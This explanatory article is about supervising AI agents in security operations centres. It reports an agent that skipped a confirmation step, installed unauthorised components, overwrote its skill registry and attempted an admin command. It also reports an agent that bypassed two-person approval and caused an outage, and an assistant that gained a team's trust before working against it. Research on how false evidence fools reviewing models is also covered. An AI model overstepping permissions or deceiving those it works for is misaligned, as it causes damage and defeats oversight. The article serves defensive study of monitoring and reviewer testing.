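The agent skipped the installer's confirmation question. The installation added 107 unauthorised components and overwrote the registry that listed the agent's 17 original skills. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine and tried to run an administrator command, which the machine's permissions blocked. Twelve minutes after the conversation began, the researcher noticed, asked the agent what it was installing and told it to stop.

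The oversight agent found the machine-wide package during a routine review 18 hours later and removed it. But it missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which a forensic review uncovered days later. A SOC reviewer could make a similar mistake by reversing one harmful change and closing the case without checking what else the agent had altered.

No attacker was involved, and a single case can't show how often such failures happen. Cuadros and Maiga don't claim that the article caused the installation, since the agent already favoured the tool, had conflicting instructions and could run almost any command. But the case shows that a refusal sent only as a message may not stop an agent. If software had enforced the earlier decision, the meaning of "continué" wouldn't have mattered.

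Supervision has failed in other deployments too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) analysed 695 incidents and found cases where people stopped supervising a system closely while it still seemed to work. In one 2025 incident, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a required two-person approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Incident collections leave out cases where oversight worked, so they can't show how often it fails.

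### Models as reviewers

A second model is an attractive substitute for a human reviewer because it doesn't get tired and can review every action. But if it reads the same false records as the first model, such as an invented login history, it may reach the same false conclusion. A model from another company might avoid a weakness specific to the first one, but the records would still be false.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) measured how false evidence affects models that check code for vulnerabilities. They gave the models functions from real software, along with notes in the style of an automated analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing one was missing. The study covered eleven model configurations from four vendors and 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions.

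The false assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and often found it. Similarly, false all-clears misled Bono's analysts much more than false "malicious" verdicts did, because an assurance gives a reviewer a reason to stop looking.

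Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Telling them to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points in the first set of tests but failed when Liu and Gao repeated it on new functions. A better method was to check each claim against the code in a separate request and then show the model which claims had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

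This method works only if the model has something reliable to check the claim against. Liu and Gao's models had the code, but a model reviewing a login history would need an independent record.

A reviewing model can also watch how another agent behaves over time. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, used recordings of 25 trivia teams, each with three people and an AI assistant. The assistant helped its team for ten rounds to gain trust, then worked against it for fifteen. The researchers asked models to identify the harmful periods from the chat, the answers chosen and how much the players trusted each teammate, without seeing the questions. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the models saw the correct answers.)

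Given ten rounds at a time, GPT-4.1 was right 81% of the time and o3 82%, but GPT-4o scored 51%, about the same as guessing. Given a single round, every model without extra training labelled everything harmless. With extra training, GPT-4.1-mini reached about 78% when the researchers waited for three suspicious rounds before raising an alarm, but a security operations centre (SOC) might have to act sooner.

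These results come from old models and a game, not from security work. The assistant was also deliberately hostile and changed its behaviour partway through. A SOC agent misled by a forged record is still trying to help and may behave as it did before, so a model used to detect hostile behaviour could miss the error.

### Testing the reviewers

A SOC can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them cases with known ones. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries", and *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses the term "reliance drills" for tests of whether people notice wrong AI advice. A good starting point is Bono's method of taking a past case with a known answer, reversing the agent's conclusion and attaching a plausible explanation. The SOC should also plant false records, such as a forged maintenance notice, because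 attackers deceive agents through the evidence as well as the summary.

The test should also include correct recommendations, or a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. Some cases should come without a recommendation, to show how much the agent's advice changes the reviewer's decisions. Software must stop approved test actions from running and keep the false cases out of the agent's memory and the SOC's statistics.

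A few test cases can't measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. Most SOCs would have to combine results from several reviewers or many months to get useful figures.

The timing of a test can also distort its result. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent had visibly failed in the task immediately before. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. A SOC that tested its reviewers just after a well-publicised mistake would probably overestimate how well they usually perform.

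Repeated tests can also help identify why reviewers miss errors. If they do much worse with wrong advice than with none, automation bias is the likely cause. If their results get worse during a shift, fatigue is more likely. If their unaided results decline over months, they may be losing skill. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed canaries with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the scores to judge staff.
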